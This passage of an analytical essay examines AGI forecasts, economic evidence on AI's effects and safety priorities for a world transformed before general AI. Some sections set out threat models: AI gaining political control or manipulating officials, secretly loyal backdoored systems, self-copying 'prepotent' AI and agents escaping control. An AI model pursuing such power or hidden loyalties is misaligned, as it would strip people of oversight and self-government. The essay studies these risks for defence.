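More people are using AI, though mostly for a small part of their work. Mint (2026) reports estimates for American workers by Alex Bick of the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis and colleagues. The table also includes Census Bureau figures for US firms and an August 2026 survey of companies by the consultancy McKinsey.

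| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| US workers using generative AI at work | 31% (November 2024) | 41% (November 2025) |
| Share of US work hours involving generative AI | 4.1% (late 2024) | 5.7% (mid-2025) |
| US firms using AI (Census Bureau) | About 18% (November 2025) | About 22% (July 2026) |
| Companies with revenue above $1 billion that are expanding their use of AI agents (McKinsey) | 27% (2025) | 40% (2026) |
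| Companies reporting any effect of AI on operating earnings (McKinsey) | 37% (2025) | 37% (2026) |

In McKinsey's figures, the use of agents spread quickly while the share of companies seeing any effect on earnings stayed flat. But the effect may have grown at companies that already saw one, and the share would not reflect that.

The hours figures allow a rough estimate of AI's effect on productivity. Reviews of real workplaces find that AI makes people 15% to 30% more productive at the tasks they use it for. The share of hours involving AI rose by 1.6 percentage points, so the extra gain is between 0.016 × 0.15 and 0.016 × 0.30, or about 0.25% to 0.5% of output. Mint considers this estimate almost certainly too high, because it assumes that workers make good use of all the time they save. The estimate relies on usage data from mid-2025, before companies began using agents widely.

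In software, a large gain in one task can lead to a much smaller gain in finished products. In September 2026, MIT Sloan reported on a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. If both figures described the same group of programmers, each release would involve about twice as much coding activity as before. Some of that activity may have improved the software. But people still had to decide what to build, check it and find users, and AI had sped up those steps much less.

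Productivity growth across the US economy looks ordinary. Output per hour in business outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The long-run average is about 2%. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports faster growth within the quarter, at an annual rate of 3.6%, and an average of 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. That is a real improvement, but the period starts three years before ChatGPT. Workers' share of output fell to 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Economists would expect such a fall if machines were taking over work, though one quarter's figure can't show that AI caused it.

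GDP growth looks more impressive. The latest estimate for the third quarter of 2026 is an annual rate of 4.3%, up from a first estimate of 3.4%. Most of the upward revision to investment came from new data on software prices (The Rio Times, *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%*, 2026), and the growth estimate could change again in late December. Single quarters are also a poor guide. In February 2026, the estimate for the last quarter of 2025 was 1.4%, but the chart in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) now shows 0.2%.

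Some of this growth comes from AI, but more from building it than from using it. *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) credits AI investment and consumer spending. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, estimated that data centres and related investment accounted for about 90% of US growth in the first half of 2025, although his calculation didn't subtract imported chips. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever finds a good use for it. Research at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco found that productivity gains were close to zero without the effect of such investment.

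Financial markets don't seem to expect a transformation soon either. If people expected to be much richer in a few years, they would save less and borrow more, which would push up interest rates. Halperin's rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of growth adds about one point to real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. Real rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, and he attributes some of the rise to spending on data centres. But Astra's release added little to them. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, economists at MIT, found that when companies release major models, the yields on long-term government bonds tend to drop, by an average of over 0.1 percentage points. Investors can be wrong, and they may know less about AI than the people building it.

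### Can AGI leave the world unchanged?

The economic record rules out a transformation so far. A new industrial revolution would perhaps triple growth, with productivity rising by around 6% a year for decades. Productivity growth of 2.1% is far below that, and even the quarter with 4.3% GDP growth was no faster than the US economy has often grown without AI.

The record is too short to establish that AGI is compatible with little change. Less than two years have passed since o3's release, and only a few months since Astra's. Electricity took about 40 years to give its main boost to American growth. Computers took less time, but they were still slow. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the statistics, and productivity growth recovered only about a decade later, as Messer (2026) notes in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*.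 Messer, who founded an AI company, expects AI to take five to eight years. Even on that schedule, the economy of 2026 would look much as it does if o3 was AGI.

Some doubters use the same record to argue that AGI hasn't arrived. Quattrociocchi and colleagues, for example, cite low estimates of AI's economic effect and the small number of firms reporting good returns. This is reasonable evidence that today's systems can't do most jobs reliably. But if a weak economic effect always counts against a system being AGI, nobody could ever observe AGI without transformation, however long it lasted. Deciding whether AGI has arrived requires evidence from tests and workplace trials, separate from growth figures.

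Most claims that AGI is here rest on loose standards, such as Cowen's or Mollick's. A system that meets only those standards may still need constant supervision, and few people expected such a system to transform the economy within two years. Patel predicts rapid change from a system that learns on the job, but no such system has been available to test that prediction.

Cowen's claim about o3 may never be tested cleanly, because by the time most firms have reorganised around AI, they will be using much better models. If growth then accelerates, nobody will be able to say how much o3 would have achieved by itself. If it doesn't, the disappointing result will reflect the performance of the later models.

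## Which milestone should a forecast be about?

A forecast should be about impact if its users want to know when the economy or daily life will change, and about capability if they want some warning of that change. Anyone who needs both should forecast when AGI will arrive, how long its effects will take to appear, and how likely a transformation is without AGI. Most published forecasts cover only AGI, and their dates differ by decades, partly because they answer different questions.

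### How the wording changes the date

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has separate questions about "weakly general" and "general" AI. Both require a single unified software system, so a collection of separate programs wouldn't count. The tests for general AI are harder. Manifold, another forecasting site, has a copy of the general AI question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which includes a two-hour conversation in which the AI has to pass for a person while judges try to identify it as an AI.

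In February 2025, Metaculus's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* showed median dates of October 2027 for weakly general AI and July 2032 for general AI. By July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed August 2028 and October 2032. The harder tests for general AI therefore add four to five years to the median forecast.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets a higher standard for AGI. The system must be commercially available, cost at most five times as much as the human labour, and beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The median expert on the Institute's panel forecast AGI for 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions, forecast it for 2047.

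The date of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, so it is easy to misquote. The median expert puts the chance of that arrival at 80%. Someone who gave both answers would think AGI only 40% likely by 2050, and would reach 50% in the late 2050s. The question also depends on whether most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, so it is partly a forecast of opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report on the panel after readers pointed out an error in how it had presented a question of this kind.

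AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, found the largest gap. Its definitions look similar:

- High-level machine intelligence is AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- Full automation of labour comes when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

In the group's fourth survey, from December 2024, the median date for every task was 2042 and the median date for every occupation was 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The researchers couldn't fully explain the 56-year gap. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the previous survey, also shows a large gap, with median dates of 2047 and 2116.

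AI Impacts defines both milestones by what machines *could* do, so the delay between building AI and using it shouldn't explain this gap. If machines could do every task, they could presumably do every occupation, so the date for occupations shouldn't be later. Perhaps people think of tests when asked about "every task" and of nurses and priests when asked about "every occupation". The researchers' answers depend so much on the wording that neither date deserves much confidence. The sample is also limited, since only about 10% of the researchers invited replied, and people at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

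| Forecast | What has to be true | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | One system passes a set of tests | 2028 |
| Metaculus, "general" AI | One system passes a harder set | 2032 |
| AI Impacts, every task | AI could do each task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | Most of the panel agrees that AI beats top professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
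| AI Impacts, every occupation | Machines could do each occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 |

None of these forecasts is about transformation, but the Institute's panel also answered a question about AI's impact, using a scale by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and Level 9 is a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. On average, the experts gave AI a 24% chance of reaching Level 9 by 2040 and an 11% chance of reaching Level 10, which is comparable to the rise of humans. Together, these give a 35% chance of an impact roughly as large as the one Karnofsky describes.

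The panel's forecast for AGI implies a chance of only about 20% by 2039. Taken at face value, the forecasts mean the experts think AI is more likely to transform the world by 2040 (35%) than to count as AGI by about the same date. At least 15 of those 35 percentage points must be for transformation without AGI. The comparison is rough, because one figure is an average and the other comes from medians, and because it is easier to imagine a big impact than to check an AI against every office job. But the result makes sense, because the definition of AGI is so strict that an AI that was hopeless at one profession in fifty would fail it.

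### What growth do economists expect if AI becomes very capable?

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked people to forecast growth under three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, which is close to AGI, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. A task counts only if AI can do it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The researchers told forecasters that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation or other obstacles might delay its use.

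Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. If it happened, the median economist expected the US economy to grow by 3.5% a year in 2050, compared with 2.5% when no scenario was assumed. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the difference would make the economy 25% larger by 2050. That would be a large gain, but annual US growth was as fast in the 1990s. The median economist therefore expects that, in the rapid scenario, something close to AGI would exist for twenty years without causing a change comparable to the Industrial Revolution.

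The economists weren't sure of this. Their 80% range for growth in the rapid scenario ran from 1% to 7%, which leaves roughly a one-in-ten chance of growth above 7%. A tripling of growth to around 6% would count as a new industrial revolution by the rough standard used earlier. Erdil and Besiroglu are much more optimistic. According to Karger and colleagues, the pair give explosive growth about a 50% chance by 2100 if somebody develops AI that can broadly replace human labour. Part of the difference is that their forecast covers an extra fifty years.

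Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a finding that only 5.2% of the variance in the forecasts comes from differences between scenarios. Most of the rest comes from disagreement about the effects of the same AI. If that is right, a better forecast of AGI would barely improve a forecast of growth.

Other evidence suggests that disagreement about capability matters more. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) surveyed American adults and the staff of Anthropic, which published the research. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least four-fifths of their current work by 2030, but only 5% of US workers expected this for their own jobs. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong, so the groups seem to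 disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do. Both findings could hold, because Karger and colleagues studied disagreement among forecasters who were considering long-run growth rather than unemployment.

### Karnofsky's estimate of at least 10%

In 2016, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. His evidence included a survey that asked leading researchers about "high-level machine intelligence". Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who ran the survey, defined this as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, a much lower standard than AI Impacts uses for the same phrase. The researchers' median date for a 10% chance of it was 2024 and the mean was 2034, both within Karnofsky's 20 years.

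Karnofsky considered AI that can do most professions "mostly a more restrictive concept" than transformative AI. If such AI always counts as transformative, a 10% chance of it implies at least a 10% chance of transformative AI. But the inference fails to the extent that human-level AI can arrive without a transformation. If only 70% of such arrivals would bring a transformation by the forecast date, the survey supports a 7% chance of transformative AI, and the remaining 3% would have to come from other routes.

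How much this matters depends on which of Karnofsky's definitions we use. He made his forecast with the detailed one, and AI that could do the work of most professions would nearly meet its test about jobs if it were cheap enough. The gap between the two milestones is much wider on his short definition. If human-level AI arrived in 2034 and took twenty years to change the world, that change would be complete eighteen years after his deadline.

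A survey respondent who gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2024 presumably gave it a higher chance by 2036. The chance of transformative AI by 2036 could therefore be above 10% even though human-level AI might change little.

Karnofsky relied less on surveys than on long discussions with three researchers he knew well, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. He thought most survey respondents had answered off the cuff and might be unusually enthusiastic about AI. The three researchers were drawing up a list of the main unsolved problems in AI, and it didn't look especially long. Karnofsky thought that perhaps one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning might let AI outperform people in enough fields to be transformative.

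That argument also infers what AI will change from what it can do, so it has the same gap under the short definition. As an estimate of capability, 10% by 2036 looks cautious given the progress of the past ten years. It is still unclear whether it was also cautious as an estimate of transformation, though the Institute's experts now give a much higher figure for 2040.

### How to combine the routes

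A forecaster can avoid this problem by estimating each route to transformation separately. She adds the chance of transformation through AGI to the chance through other routes, and subtracts the overlap so that she doesn't count the same future twice. If the routes are independent, the formula is:

P = q × A + B − (q × A × B)

P is the chance of transformation by some year. A is the chance that AGI arrives early enough for its effects to appear by then, and q is the chance that it would have those effects at all. B is the chance of transformation by any other route.

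At the start of 2027, a hypothetical forecaster thinks AGI doesn't exist yet, but gives it a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2032 and an 80% chance by the end of 2044. At first, she assumes that AGI is certain to transform the world after a fixed delay. Her median date for AGI transforming the world is then 2034 if the delay is 2 years, and 2052 if it is 20 years.

She also gives narrow AI and collections of services a 1% chance each year of transforming the world without AGI. Over 20 years, that comes to 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The table shows what she should expect by the end of 2046.

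| | 2-year delay | 20-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Median date for the AGI route | 2034 | 2052 |
| Chance through AGI by the end of 2046 | 80% | 0% |
| Chance through other routes | 18% | 18% |
| Total chance of transformation | 84% | 18% |

Her beliefs about when AGI will arrive are the same in both columns, but the longer delay lowers her chance of transformation by 2046 from 84% to 18%. AGI then contributes nothing by that date, so her whole forecast comes from the small yearly chance of transformation from other causes.

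She may also doubt that AGI would transform the world at all. If she lowers q from 100% to 70%, her total with a 2-year delay falls to 64%. Her median date for the AGI route is then later than 2034, because the probability of AGI has to reach about 71% before the route's probability can reach 50%.

If she thinks the two delays are equally likely, she should average the two totals, which gives 51%. Averaging the delays instead would be a mistake. A single delay of 11 years would require AGI by the end of 2035, which she thinks is at least 50% likely, so her total would be 59% or more.

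The formula also assumes that the routes are independent, which they may not be. Cheaper computing would probably help both AGI and narrow AI, and a ban might stop both. She could allow for this by making one forecast for a world where computing stays cheap and another for a world where it doesn't, then weighting each by how likely that world is.

Forecasters still have little evidence to help them choose q and the delay. They could get some by asking experts what they would expect after a particular test result, as METR (2025) did with the Forecasting Research Institute in a pilot survey of only eight experts and ten superforecasters. Participants were asked whether AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six from 2018 to 2024. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experts put the chance at 20% and superforecasters at 8%, but the superforecasters'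 estimate rose to 18% if AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects. The same method could link AGI to economic growth.

### Should forecasters watch world output?

People also disagree about which signs would show that AI was changing the world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed calling an AI takeoff "slow" if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with 100% for a one-year doubling. At about 3% a year, output takes 23 years to double, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would involve far faster growth in world output than any in history.

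The test is useful because it is definite and shows whether the world would get a few years of obvious, dramatic change before the most extreme change. Ajeya Cotra, another AI forecaster, similarly defines transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it wherever it was profitable.

Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that GDP growth is a poor guide to the moment that matters most, the "point of no return" when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. It could be the day somebody deploys a dangerous system, or an earlier period of gradually losing influence.

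Kokotajlo argues that faster growth and a point of no return would both be effects of more capable AI. Each might require different abilities and take a different amount of time to follow from them, so there is no strong reason to expect the two together. He thinks the point of no return could easily come years earlier. To speed up the world economy, people might have to design new products, test them and build factories. An AI might need far less to gain political control, or to persuade the right officials to ignore its critics.

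Cost could also separate them. An AI that costs $1 million a day to run would be too expensive for ordinary office work, but a political faction might still pay for it as a secret adviser. Or rival governments might keep their best AI to themselves, so that it changed the balance of power without ever being sold.

Kokotajlo uses European conquest as a historical example. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and other peoples could no longer do much to stop them. Yet world output was still roughly on its old path, and growth didn't pick up much until about 1850. He admits that the analogy is loose, but it does show that power can shift greatly before economic growth speeds up.

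One objection is that AI should raise growth at least a little before it causes a point of no return, because there are many ways to be economically useful and few ways to cause a point of no return. Kokotajlo answers that AI might need to automate perhaps 30% of human tasks to speed up growth noticeably, and that by then it might also be able to do whatever a point of no return requires. The 30% is a guess, and less automation might be enough.

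*Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* raises another problem with using output as the milestone. If governments keep AI from changing industries such as housing and medicine, AI tools could become very powerful while growth stayed ordinary. Output would then not reflect the change in capability, even without any point of no return.

Kokotajlo is right that ordinary growth wouldn't show that AI was safe. But a point of no return would be very hard to observe, perhaps even after it had passed, so it can't replace output as something to measure. He accepts that the market value of the leading AI projects would be a better guide than world output. Market value would probably change sooner, though it also changes with investors' moods.

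Another early sign is how much of their own research AI companies hand over to AI. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every workday of human labour by November 2026. Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. These figures can rise long before national output does, but they measure how much work AI does, not how much faster research goes. Forecasters should watch them alongside output, because if only one grew steadily, that would help show where the delay was.

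### Which questions can somebody settle?

A forecast is most useful if people can later agree on whether it was right. A laboratory can answer capability questions early by testing a system before anybody sells it. The answers also depend less on wars, elections and regulation than answers about transformative AI do, so they are more informative about AI itself.

A test for AGI is hard to agree on. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no event marks the arrival of AGI as clearly as an explosion marked the arrival of nuclear weapons. They criticise forecasting questions based on exams, such as one Metaculus question about human-machine parity, because developers can train AI to pass the exam without making it useful.

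A vaguer definition isn't a good alternative, because people can disagree about whether the same AI systems meet it. In October 2026, Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said it already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), while others expected to wait years. The Forecasting Research Institute's majority vote at least guarantees an answer, but the result can change because people have changed their minds about what the word means.

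Impact questions rely on statistics that AI companies don't produce, and training a model to raise world output is much harder than training it to raise its test score. However, the answers to these questions come late, and governments revise the figures. Growth also has many causes, so a question about whether AI caused a boom needs a rule for deciding whether it did.

Both kinds of question should, where possible, leave open how the AI works. Muehlhauser made this point in his 2016 review of AI forecasts, arguing that it is usually easier to predict what technology will do than how it will do it. A question that requires a single system could remain unresolved for years after a collection of services had taken over most office work.

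One practical approach is to ask forecasters two questions. The first could be whether, by 2032, independent workplace trials will show that AI does a random sample of office jobs as well as experienced staff and at a lower total cost. The second could be whether US productivity will grow by an average of at least 6% a year over some ten-year period before 2060. Forecasters would answer the second question twice, once assuming the trials succeed by 2032 and once assuming they don't. The difference between each forecaster's two answers would show how much they think AGI matters for growth, and official statistics would eventually show whose forecast was closest.

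## What should safety work put first if transformation comes before general AI?

If transformation comes before general AI, safety work should first try to prevent the harms that would be hardest to undo. The clearest examples are an engineered pandemic and a seizure of power backed by automated police and soldiers. In this world, AI is changing society as much as the industrial revolution did, but people still choose what it does. An AI could follow its instructions perfectly and still do great harm, either because the person instructing it wants to hurt others or because careless users outcompete careful ones.

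Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, distinguishes misuse and accidents from "structural risks", which are hard to blame on anyone in particular. His example is the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg, strategic bombers and climate change. A more careful engine designer couldn't have prevented these. AI could do harm both through deliberate attacks and through changes that nobody intends.

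### Attacks with narrow systems

Someone who wants to cause a disaster needs only the abilities the disaster requires. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* gives the example of an expert who uses a model that is good at biology to develop a new biological weapon. The article predicts that if AI's abilities stay as uneven as they have been, the first harms to society as a whole will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre elsewhere.

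*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the largest experiment on whether AI helps beginners do this kind of laboratory work, found no clear effect. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups had 39 four-hour sessions to teach themselves five tasks that together stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no scientific instructions.

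Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus, which was the study's main measure. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, 68.8% against 55.3%, though that gap could be due to chance. The AI group also did better on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

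So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, so they didn't test whether a beginner could obtain these or carry out a whole project.

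The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots didn't give beginners a virologist's skills. It is much weaker evidence about newer models. It doesn't apply to Transformer's example of an expert using a specialised model, because the expert would already have most of the skills the beginners lacked.

The best evidence on cyber attacks comes from 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and both OpenAI and Anthropic kept their models' strongest hacking abilities from the general public. These models were much broader than a specialist hacking tool, but they probably weren't AGI by the stricter definitions.

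Researchers should repeat the laboratory trial with current models and more skilled users, since the risk may have grown. Companies can restrict dangerous functions to vetted users and give defenders early access, so they can find and fix security flaws before attackers can use the same abilities. Screening buyers of synthetic DNA would also help, because an attacker with excellent advice still needs materials.

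### Power that depends on fewer people

Even dictators rely on soldiers, police and officials to keep them in power, and these people can refuse orders. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow collapsed after troops declined to storm the parliament building. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines the risk that AI will remove this check.

Davidson and colleagues focus on AI that surpasses the best human experts in the fields that matter most for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. An AI could reach that level in these fields without being good at everything. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are the most likely to plot a coup, and that one could succeed even in an established democracy. Cheap AI surveillance would also make resistance harder.

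Ownership could concentrate power less visibly. According to *New 80k problem profile*, automation could reduce the value of human labour and give small groups large AI workforces. An owner who needs no staff doesn't have to worry about strikes or resignations. Power is still fairly spread out, though. Rose Hadshar (2025) notes that no company earns as much as 1% of GDP and that over 2 billion people live in electoral democracies.

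Nobody has yet used AI to stage a coup, so the evidence is mostly about what rulers depend on now. It supports the claim that automated forces would remove an important obstacle to coups, but it doesn't show how likely anyone is to attempt one, or whether rivals with similar AI would stop them.

Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to enforce rules against misuse, share their best systems with several parties, and check those systems for secret loyalties. An AI with a secret loyalty might serve an army reliably for years until the person who tampered with it gave it instructions. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, which would make it harder for one supplier to control an entire army or civil service.

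Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that powerful people might remove such safeguards once they become inconvenient. Rules on automated forces are therefore more likely to hold if governments adopt them while soldiers can still refuse to help break them. The profile also warns that badly executed plans could backfire, and advises most people to keep the risk in mind instead of working on it directly.

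### Institutions that stop needing people

People could also lose influence without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments, economies and cultures serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. These institutions also depend on human work and thought, which gives them an incentive to keep people educated, healthy and reasonably content. The paper suggests that the second reason may matter more, though it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

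Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on workers and their spending. A general strike would soon leave it short of money. If it instead got 90% of its revenue from a few companies that ran on AI, it could ignore the strike for much longer. It would also have less financial reason to fund schools.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue. These governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and citizens who pay little tax have less influence over them. The comparison is useful but imperfect, since Norway has plenty of oil and remains a democracy. That may be because it already had strong institutions when it found the oil, and it also still needs its workers.

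Competition could keep the process going even if most people disliked it, because companies and countries that insist on human approval may fall behind those that don't. Solving one problem can also create another. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could still buy what they needed, but they would depend on the state much more than it depended on them.

Part of this argument applies to a later period, when AI is much more general. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted AI progress as an assumption they share. Kulveit and colleagues describe machines eventually outcompeting people in almost every role, and AI that could do this would be AGI on many definitions. Without AGI, some essential work would still need people, and those who did it would keep some bargaining power. But if only electricians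 and nurses, for example, were essential, everyone else could still lose a lot of influence.

Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of work:

- Measuring human influence, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes.
- Limiting AI's influence through taxes, required human oversight and restrictions on what AI may own.
- Strengthening people's influence, perhaps with faster democratic procedures or AI delegates that represent them.
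- Researching how to keep a whole society of people and machines working in people's interests.

They expect the limits to be mostly stopgaps, because companies and countries would have strong reasons to evade them, and they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process. Measurement is the best place to start. It takes fewer resources than the other proposals, and it would show whether the problem was real before governments gave up some of AI's benefits to prevent it. One figure to watch is labour's share of US output, which fell to a record low in 2026.

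### Persuasion and dependence

AI could also make it harder for people to notice these problems and agree on what to do about them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how persuasive AI is in four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and then rated their agreement again.

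The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, received about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's views 8.3 points more than a conversation about something else did, and AI moved views 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Debaters who practised against the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

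AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It normally made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When it had to write as slowly and briefly as a debater, it made about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with an unrelated conversation, while professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

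Most of the effect had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. A single conversation is therefore unlikely to change someone's politics for long, though one just before an election could still affect a vote. The participants were also paid volunteers whose conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and many voters would stop reading sooner.

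People who talk to AI every day might be affected more. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI can offer almost unlimited patience and affection, so people may come to rely on it as a friend and adviser as well as a source of news. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test this kind of dependence, and there is much less evidence that this dependence damages public debate than that AI can win an argument.

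Persuasive AI might help whoever can afford the best models, or the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for. If it were cheap, it could also help small charities compete with richer ones. Labelling messages as AI-generated may not protect people much, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which it didn't make the messages less persuasive. Developers would have to make their models more accurate, and outsiders would need to check whether they had succeeded. Researchers should also follow people through months of ordinary use, because repeated contact is the main way these temporary effects could become lasting.

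### Three views of advanced AI

How urgent each of these problems seems depends partly on what people expect advanced AI to look like. Dafoe describes three perspectives. He discusses the policies for the second and third largely together, so the table separates those policies only approximately.

| Perspective | What advanced AI looks like | What it brings forward |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | One or a few agents far more capable than people | Technical safety, good practice at the leading laboratories, less racing between them, and rules for controlling a superintelligence |
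| Ecology | Many agents, services and companies that interact | Cooperation between systems, and limits on competition that sacrifices human values |
| General-purpose technology | A technology like steam or electricity | Policies on jobs, monopolies, surveillance and military stability |

A world where transformation comes first seems to fit the second or third perspective better. These perspectives bring in many people who don't think of themselves as working on AI safety, such as competition lawyers and experts on nuclear weapons. Dafoe suggests that fairly ordinary improvements in sensors, cyberweapons and autonomous weapons could raise the risk of nuclear war, even if no AI has goals of its own. If better sensors let one country find another's hidden missiles, the second might fear losing them in a surprise attack and be quicker to fire.

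Dafoe regards the three perspectives as compatible and recommends a broad portfolio of work. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he discussed why making AI cooperative might be about as important as aligning it. In the handbook chapter *AI Governance* (2022), he also recommends "scalable governance", meaning work on present problems that will remain useful for more extreme ones. Independent audits are a plausible example, since they could uncover bias in a hiring system now and secret loyalties in AI systems later.

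### Could a transformation become unstoppable?

A transformation could become unstoppable without general AI. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, call AI "prepotent" if its deployment would meet two conditions:

- It would change the world at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
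- No group of people could stop or reverse the change, even if everyone in the group agreed to try.

Prepotent AI is a type of transformative AI. It could be one system or many, and it needn't have general intelligence. Critch and Krueger list three abilities that might each be enough to make AI prepotent: doing science and engineering better than all the world's experts together, copying itself too fast for people to respond, and manipulating whole nations into giving up control of their resources. The first would require very broad abilities, but the second might not. A virus, for example, can kill a far more intelligent animal because it only has to get past the immune system.

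AI can also become prepotent after people start using it. A network of automated mines and factories might be easy to shut down at first, but impossible once it could rebuild itself faster than people could dismantle it. Developers should therefore test for such abilities without waiting for anyone to announce AGI, and governments should make sure they can still shut down the systems they rely on.

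The definition of prepotent AI doesn't cover every transformation that people would fail to stop. If everyone could end a harmful form of competition by agreeing to, the AI involved isn't prepotent, even if they never agree. Critch and Krueger recognise a similar possibility, in which humanity could prevent its own extinction at every stage but never does. Preventing that outcome would take better agreements between companies and countries as well as better technology.

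### Are these harms recoverable?

Someone could accept all this and still want safety work to concentrate on general agents. Societies have recovered from epidemics, dictatorships and propaganda, and governments already employ many people to deal with disease, hacking and monopolies. But if a general agent escaped human control, people might never regain it, and few researchers work on preventing that. Even Transformer, which warns about narrow AI, accepts that the risk of losing control depends on AGI.

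This objection has some force against worries about persuasion, since the measured effects mostly fade, but it is less convincing about power. Past societies often recovered because soldiers changed sides, workers went on strike or voters removed a government. Defections and strikes would matter less if armies and workplaces were automated, and a government that no longer needed its citizens could more easily ignore voters. A dictatorship with a loyal automated army might last far longer than earlier ones.

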